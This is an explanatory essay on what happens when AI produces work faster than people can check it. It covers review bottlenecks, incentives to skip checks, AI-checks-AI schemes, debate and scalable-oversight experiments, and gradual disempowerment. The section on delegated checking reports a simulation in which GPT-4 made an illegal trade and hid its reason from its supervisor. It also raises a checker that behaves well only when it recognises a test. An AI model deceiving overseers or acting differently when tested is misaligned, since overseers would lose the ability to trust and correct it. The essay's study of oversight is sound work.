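All these designs try to make an approval more reliable, but Lovén argues that people must also accept it as authoritative. He thinks AI now makes it easy to produce judgements that look competent, such as rankings, reviews and certificates, whereas economists have often said that AI makes prediction easy while human judgement stays scarce. He concludes that institutions such as courts and journals run short of other things, including two that faster checking can't supply.

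Legitimacy is the social authority to call a judgement authoritative. Lovén compares it to a shared stock that grows when an institution's judgements match reality and shrinks when it issues judgements that no person has verified. "Integration capacity" is how much judgement an institution can delegate to AI before its community stops treating the results as authoritative. An institution with a fast and accurate AI reviewer might therefore still be unable to use it for every decision.

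Lovén's essay is an opinion piece without data, but recent events provide a rough test of his claim that acceptance is separate from accuracy. The Association for Human Mathematics rejected OpenAI's October release as a whole, mainly because of who had done the work and how, so its objections would remain even if every proof were correct. This supports Lovén's claim, although the association's members had already decided against AI.

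By contrast, mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it. Anyone could rerun its computer checks, but only OpenAI could run the model behind the October papers. A community's tolerance for delegating work to machines therefore seems to depend more on what it delegates and who controls the machine than on how much it delegates.

Some communities that seem unwilling to accept AI-written content may instead lack the capacity to review it. English Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written articles when they were struggling to check them, while X has published thousands of AI-written notes, showing each one only after enough people supported it.

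Legitimacy and integration capacity are also hard to tell apart. Lovén defines integration capacity by the point where people stop accepting an institution's judgements, which is also where its legitimacy runs out. Integration capacity therefore looks more like the lower limit of legitimacy than a separate constraint.

Lovén proposes three ways to measure the limit: an index of legitimacy that accounts for how much AI use an institution discloses, the rate at which the people it serves dissent, and the share who choose a human-only service when they can. The last is the easiest to collect, but people might choose human reviewers because they expect them to be kinder or more accurate. To separate these motives, a journal could give authors decisions of the same quality, truthfully tell half of them that an AI system had made the decision, and compare how many in each group appealed or sent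 their next paper elsewhere. If authors rejected the AI decisions more often, a journal that replaced its referees with a more accurate AI could lose authors even though its decisions improved.

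## What happens when checking is slower than production

If people can't check work as fast as it is produced, an organisation has to either limit its output to what they can review or let some work through unchecked. Organisations become more tempted to skip review as AI gets faster.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the rest of the job allows. If human review is a share *h* of the work and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

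1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a report takes 80 hours to produce and 20 hours to review, so *h* is 0.2. If AI makes production 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 20.8, which is 4.8 times faster. Even instant production would make the whole process only 5 times faster.

| Human review as a share of the original work | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is instant |
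|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Before AI, a team that skipped review could finish 25% more reports. With AI, review takes 20 of the 20.8 hours needed for each report, so skipping it lets the team finish 26 times as many.

The figure of 4.8 also assumes that people can switch from producing to reviewing. Suppose four members of a team write reports and one reviews them full-time. If the writers become 100 times faster but aren't qualified to review, the team finishes no more reports than before.

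Speeding up review helps far more than speeding up production further. If production went from 100 to 1,000 times faster, the whole job would be 5.0 times faster rather than 4.8. Doubling the speed of review instead would make the whole job 9.3 times faster.

### Ideas are cheaper than experiments

In the laboratory sciences, experiments are often the slow step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made hypotheses abundant while testing remains slow and costly, and that the gap is widening in most disciplines. Automated laboratories can help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

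One night in July 2026, Google's hypothesis-generating system Co-Scientist read more than 700 papers for Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts. It proposed 108 ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers, and rejected all but one. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, reports that Pertl and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system because it had confused the drug's target with the drug. When Pertl repeated the request weeks later and added the time and budget limits of a doctorate, Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis.

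Better ideas can partly make up for slow testing. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the AI tool Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. If AI raised the share of ideas that work from one in ten to one in three, a laboratory could make over three times as many discoveries without running more tests. Five drugs are far too few to estimate that share, and the account of Peltz's tests comes from the company that makes Co-Scientist.

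*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses and use the comparison to design a more informative next experiment. This reduces the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but not the time each one takes.

A survey suggests that scientists' backlog of untested hypotheses is already growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, enough to do about 1.2 times as much in a 40-hour week. So backlogs can grow even when AI saves scientists only a modest amount of time.

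These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem. A laboratory that used to test its only idea may now have ten, test the best one, and leave the rest untested. The survey would be more informative if it had included a question about how often the tested ideas turned out to be right.

### Why a firm might skip the check

A scientist with an untested hypothesis can leave it in a drawer. A firm with unchecked work can often sell it, and the model by Catalini and colleagues explains when it would. They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate and give each task two costs:

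cost to automate = difficulty / computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

"Computing power" here includes the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The feedback delay is the time before a mistake becomes visible, which may be milliseconds for code that doesn't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. A longer delay makes checking more expensive, even if the expert needs only an hour to review the work, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost of checking by helping experts foresee problems, but if wages rise faster than experience, hiring a better expert raises it.

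A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a worker, and has it checked if checking costs less than the firm's budget for it. This gives four possibilities:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a worker** | AI does the task and people check it | AI does the task unchecked |
| **A worker is cheaper than AI** | People do the task and others can check it | People do the task and others have to trust them |

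The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than a worker, minus the share that people can afford to check. As computing power grows, the first share approaches 100%, so if people can afford to check only 40% of tasks, the gap approaches 60 percentage points.

The gap is a poor measure of danger when some tasks are easy to check but hard to automate. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet AI does 30% of all tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the risk comes from the tasks in the top right of the table.

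An example shows why a firm would let AI do those tasks. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer, who pays that price. A worker would charge $60, while an AI agent costs $1 and a reliable human check costs $40. One in 100 unchecked AI jobs causes $10,000 of damage, an average of $100 per unchecked job, and the firm has to pay for only a tenth of the damage.

| Who does the job | Firm's profit | Average cost to others | Total benefit |
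|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| AI, with a check | $59 | $0 | $59 |
| AI, without a check | $89 | $90 | −$1 |

The firm earns most by skipping the check, although this is the only option that leaves society worse off. It would start checking if it had to pay for more than 40% of the damage. Competition makes things worse, because a firm that checks spends $41 per job and can't match the prices of one that skips the check and spends $11.

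Liability law could correct this by making firms pay for more of the damage. It works less well if the harm appears years later, if nobody can trace it to a particular firm, or if the firm goes bankrupt first.

An MIT Sloan article about the model describes something similar in software, where AI systems write more code than any individual can audit and companies often release it anyway. The article doesn't estimate how much unchecked code companies release or how much damage it does.

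Catalini and colleagues assume both cost formulas rather than estimating them from data. Their assumption that AI gets cheaper is safer than their assumption that checking stays expensive, which is already false for formal proofs because a computer can check every step. For work that needs human judgement, the survey of scientists fits the model but doesn't test it, because a growing backlog doesn't show what checking costs or whether anyone acts on untested ideas.

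### Slowing production to the pace of review

The most direct response is to produce no more than people can check. In its best form, the limit rises as checking improves. Catalini and colleagues propose a cap of this kind, which amounts to

maximum output = tolerable number of failures / (share unchecked × failure rate of unchecked work).

Suppose a hospital network leaves 30% of its AI-written treatment plans unchecked, 5% of the unchecked plans are faulty, and the network will tolerate at most 15 faulty plans a month. It can then issue 1,000 plans a month. If it leaves only 15% unchecked, it can issue 2,000. A fixed cap, such as arXiv's limit of two papers a month, gives authors no such reason to improve their checking.

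The cap depends on the failure rate of unchecked work. Random audits can estimate this rate only if failures are fairly common and show up quickly.

The main objection to slowing down is that whoever does so may lose to a rival. Catalini and colleagues describe an arms race in which each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If both countries slow down equally, neither falls behind. But whatever one country does, the other is better off speeding up, so both race and end up less safe than if they had both held back.

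That conclusion depends partly on not counting accidents as a threat to each country's security. A government that feared its own AI systems might slow down without waiting for a rival. Still, the objection is strong for companies, which can lose customers within months, and for any country that can't verify what its rivals are doing.

Slowing down also delays benefits, and how much that matters depends on what people are waiting for. If OpenAI had released its 372 families of mathematical results over a year instead of on one day, few people outside mathematics would have been worse off. But many people could die if an effective treatment for liver scarring were delayed by a year. The case for slowing production is therefore much stronger where unchecked work does harm and waiting does little harm.

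### Using results that nobody understands

People could instead use whatever works, even if they don't understand why it works. Medicine has often done this. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Waiting for the explanation would have left several generations of patients without a useful drug.

Catalini and colleagues argue that people can safely use what an AI system produces without knowing how it was produced, provided that checking the result is much easier than finding it. Their examples are the shape of a folded protein and a new mathematical proof. Similarly, two of the drugs that Co-Scientist suggested worked on liver cells, and that finding holds regardless of how a language model came up with them.

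A test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women in the late 1950s before anyone had established its long-term effects. It worked as a sedative but caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. They also cite the property company Zillow, which used a pricing model to buy houses. The model systematically overvalued them when the market shifted, and Zillow closed its house-buying business in 2021.

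Understanding why something works helps people predict when it will fail. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate whether it would hold twice the traffic, but someone who knows only that it has stood for ten years can't. Such predictions can still be wrong, as when doctors prescribed harmful drugs whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

Using a result without understanding it makes sense if failures appear quickly and people can undo the damage. For example, a company can try an unexplained method for scheduling deliveries on a few vans and return to the old one the next day. This approach wouldn't work for an unexplained pension reform, because a government can't test it for 40 years before deciding whether to keep it.

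### Letting AI do the checking

Delegated checking, in which one AI system checks another's work under human oversight, is the only one of the three responses meant to make checking as fast as production. Its advocates have a good case, because AI reviewers already find many planted errors that human reviewers miss. But if people can't check the work as well as the AI reviewer can, they need some way to tell whether it is checking properly.

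People can ask a checker for evidence that is easier to check than the work itself. A checker that reports a fault in a program can supply an input that makes the program crash, and anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that input. Showing that a program has no faults is much harder, unless someone can write a formal proof.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judge between them. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

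Suppose one AI system presents an argument with 1,000 steps and a second system, the critic, says it contains a mistake. The critic must say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds one step remains, because 2^10 is 1,024, and the judge only has to check that step.

Debate works if the argument divides into steps that someone can judge separately. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases in which a debater could make an argument so complicated that its opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't locate the faulty step, so an honest opponent had nothing convincing to show the judge.

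### Experiments on debate and assisted judging

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story they can't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

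The judges in this experiment could have understood the text but didn't have access to it, and a verified quotation can make up for that. It may help much less when someone can't follow the mathematics. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of this. Debate helped judges who couldn't see a text, but the results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters and were less capable. People relying on a superhuman checker would be closer to the second situation.

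*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the overseen system's advantage in ability grows. It treated oversight as a game between the overseer and the system, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. When the system was 400 points stronger, a gap at which the weaker chess player would score about 9% on average, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate. In three other games, including one where it had to spot a flaw hidden in code, it succeeded less than 14% of the time.

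In assisted judging, AI points out possible problems and a person makes the final decision. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so human judgement was still useful even though people found fewer bugs on their own.

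All these experiments used models far weaker than today's, on questions with known answers. The scores are out of date, but the difference between a judge who lacks information and one who lacks ability probably still matters, because better debaters don't make the judge more capable.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the errors. If the checker's errors are independent of the producer's, 10 wrong claims get through. A second independent checker would leave only one.

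Now suppose the producer and the checker share a blind spot that accounts for 70 of the 100 errors. The checker catches 27 of the other 30, so 73 errors get through. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would still leave about 70.

In their model, Catalini and colleagues multiply the rate at which AI systems drift from what people want by a large penalty whenever AI checks AI. They assume the size of the penalty and don't measure it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that such a penalty exists. AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

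Even so, a checker with a blind spot is better than none. In the example, it reduces the number of wrong claims from 100 to 73 at almost no cost. It does harm when people respond badly, for instance by dropping a human check that would have caught more. If the firm feels safe enough to publish twice as many claims, 146 wrong ones get through.

A checker could also mislead people deliberately. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reason from its supervisor, though nobody had told it to deceive. Planting known errors wouldn't reliably expose such a checker, because it might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

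Delegating the checking works best when the checker has to produce evidence that people or simple programs can confirm. If it can offer only an opinion, people have to judge it by its record, and a good record on easy cases is weak evidence of how well it will do on hard ones.

### A century of progress in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that these problems could soon arrive much faster. They estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow extremely fast, and a century of technological progress could take only a few years.

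They expect this to bring a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to control new weapons of mass destruction and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Human institutions would speed up much less. At ten times the normal pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI can make many of these decisions easier, but think some will come before AI is good or trustworthy enough to help. Other decisions could settle who controls the AI systems that would later give advice. For both reasons, they want governments to start preparing now.

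Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt that a century of progress can happen in ten years. Research would have to go ten times faster, which is impossible if more than 10% of the work can't be sped up. If experiments and trials take up 20% of the time now and don't get faster, a century of progress will take at least 20 years.

Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* points out that AI agents could work on many questions in parallel, so the number of trained human researchers would no longer limit research. Working in parallel also helps with slow checking, because a thousand five-year trials can all finish in five years if they run at the same time. But they need a thousand sets of patients and laboratories, and any result that depends on an earlier trial has to wait for that trial to finish.

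Even the slower timetable would be hard for institutions. A century of progress in 20 years would give people a fifth of the usual time to decide what to do about each discovery. Slow experiments would help a little, since they give institutions notice of what may be coming.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden crisis or rebellion by AI. The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can influence these institutions by voting, shopping elsewhere or refusing to work.

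As AI takes over reviewing, institutions need people less, so people have less power to stop something by refusing to take part. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, because a company that keeps human reviewers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that protects those reviewers' jobs loses tax revenue to other countries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of influence in different areas reinforce each other, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to shape governments and culture. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control even if most of them wanted to.

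On this view, human review has value beyond catching errors. Officials who have to sign each benefit decision can refuse to apply an unjust rule, and a government that needs thousands of their signatures has to take their objections into account. If a more accurate AI system makes the decisions, the error rate falls, but the government no longer needs the officials' agreement.

A good reply is that people keep many rights without being economically useful. Pensioners vote, own property and receive public money in every rich democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no society has yet tried to protect everyone's rights when hardly anyone's work was needed. The example shows that some people can keep their rights after they stop being economically useful, but not whether everyone would if this happened to the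 whole population.

Another reply is that people could use AI to defend their interests. An AI adviser could read every proposed law and warn someone about any that would hurt them. This would give ordinary people help that only large organisations can afford now, but it would fail if those organisations had much better systems or controlled the advisers.

The argument's most important claims are hard to test because they are about a situation that doesn't exist yet, but its early steps are more testable. Researchers could study whether governments treat citizens worse when they depend less on citizens' work and taxes, as many political scientists believe happens in some oil-rich states. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

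Some people may not regard a transfer of control as a loss. Catalini and colleagues' measure of welfare includes a number that runs from 0, if AI is only a tool, to 1, if AI systems are humanity's successors and their well-being counts as fully as ours. Choosing the number is a moral judgment. Their model handles it awkwardly because it counts unchecked work that fails its purpose as the successors' consumption, and a faulty program doesn't necessarily make any AI system better off.

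In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand over such decisions. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

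Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, but less so when AI systems complete thousands of connected tasks. If they draft a city's budget, check it, forecast its effects and answer the council's questions about it, each system is only completing a task. The councillors still vote, but they may have no independent way to tell whether a different budget would have been better.
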